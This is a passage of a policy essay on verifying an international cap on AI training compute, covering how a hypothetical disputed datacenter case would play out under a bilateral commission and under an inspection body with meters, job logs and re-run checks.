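Suppose two governments have agreed to ban training runs above 10²⁶ operations, and one has declared that its one-gigawatt campus is for commercial cloud service and inference. The other government notices that the campus draws the same power at four in the morning as at noon, and a former engineer tells its intelligence service that part of the site is training a very large model. The two governments have a commission like the one set up in 1972, but with the deadlines of the START treaty added.

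The case could stall before anyone complains, because the accuser's agencies have to agree on what to say. They will not want to expose the engineer, so the complaint probably mentions only the steady load. The host government answers within seven days that customers run non-urgent jobs at night because electricity is cheaper, which the load alone can't disprove.

The accuser then asks for the job logs and a meter on the main supply. The host replies that the logs contain its customers' secrets and offers a tour, which would show only that day's work. The case is then likely to stall for good, as the disputes over the Soviet radar and the Russian 9M729 missile did. Seven days for the reply and 30 for a special session give the campus 37 days, enough to complete three runs of 10²⁷ operations, each ten times the limit.

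The result then depends more on what the host wants than on what the campus is doing. If the host wants something badly enough, such as the right to buy foreign chips, it may accept a meter as part of a wider bargain. The commission could then record a common understanding about night-time work without anyone admitting wrongdoing. A host that wants nothing can repeat its explanation for years. An honest host could also remain under suspicion, because the commission cannot clear it without seeing the logs.

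### The campus before inspectors with access

Now suppose the same two governments belong to a larger agreement with a technical body like the one in the November 2025 draft. Before the campus opened, inspectors counted its chips and recorded the electrical pattern of its permitted work. They have a meter on its power supply, and the operator keeps a job log that it cannot alter later.

If thousands of chips trigger an alarm at once and the log lists only inference for that time, the inspectors ask to re-run 300 of the listed jobs on computers they trust. If the results match and account for what the chips were doing, the alarm came from an unusual customer job and the case can end within days, perhaps without any foreign ministry hearing of it. The procedure's main benefit is that it can clear an operator quickly, which no Soviet or American commissioner could have done in 1983.

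If the operator refuses to release the jobs because the customer is a ministry, a dispute over access can stall the case. During the dispute, the inspectors could move the re-run to a jointly guarded computing center or slow the links between groups of chips. Otherwise they would have to apply the rule that chips that cannot be verified must be off.

The host has the most reason to resist the order to switch off. It could plausibly call the alarm false, given the error rates, and the draft's rules would let a host with a seat on the council veto the order. A council on the chemical weapons model would have no veto, but its decisions would need the votes of two-thirds of its 41 members, so 14 governments could block one by abstaining. The Syrian case suggests that such a council can decide against a determined defender, but that it may take years.

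Even if the order stands, the host could ignore it. The draft allows for chips that the council could disable remotely, but Scher and colleagues cite estimates that secure mechanisms of this kind would take two to five years to develop. Without them, somebody has to persuade the host to cut the power, and the host may expel the inspectors instead. Expelling them would end the argument over purpose, since a government with an honest campus would have little to gain from it. It would also leave very little time to respond. The host might first have to replace any slow links the inspectors had imposed, but after that the whole campus could reach the limit in little more than a day.
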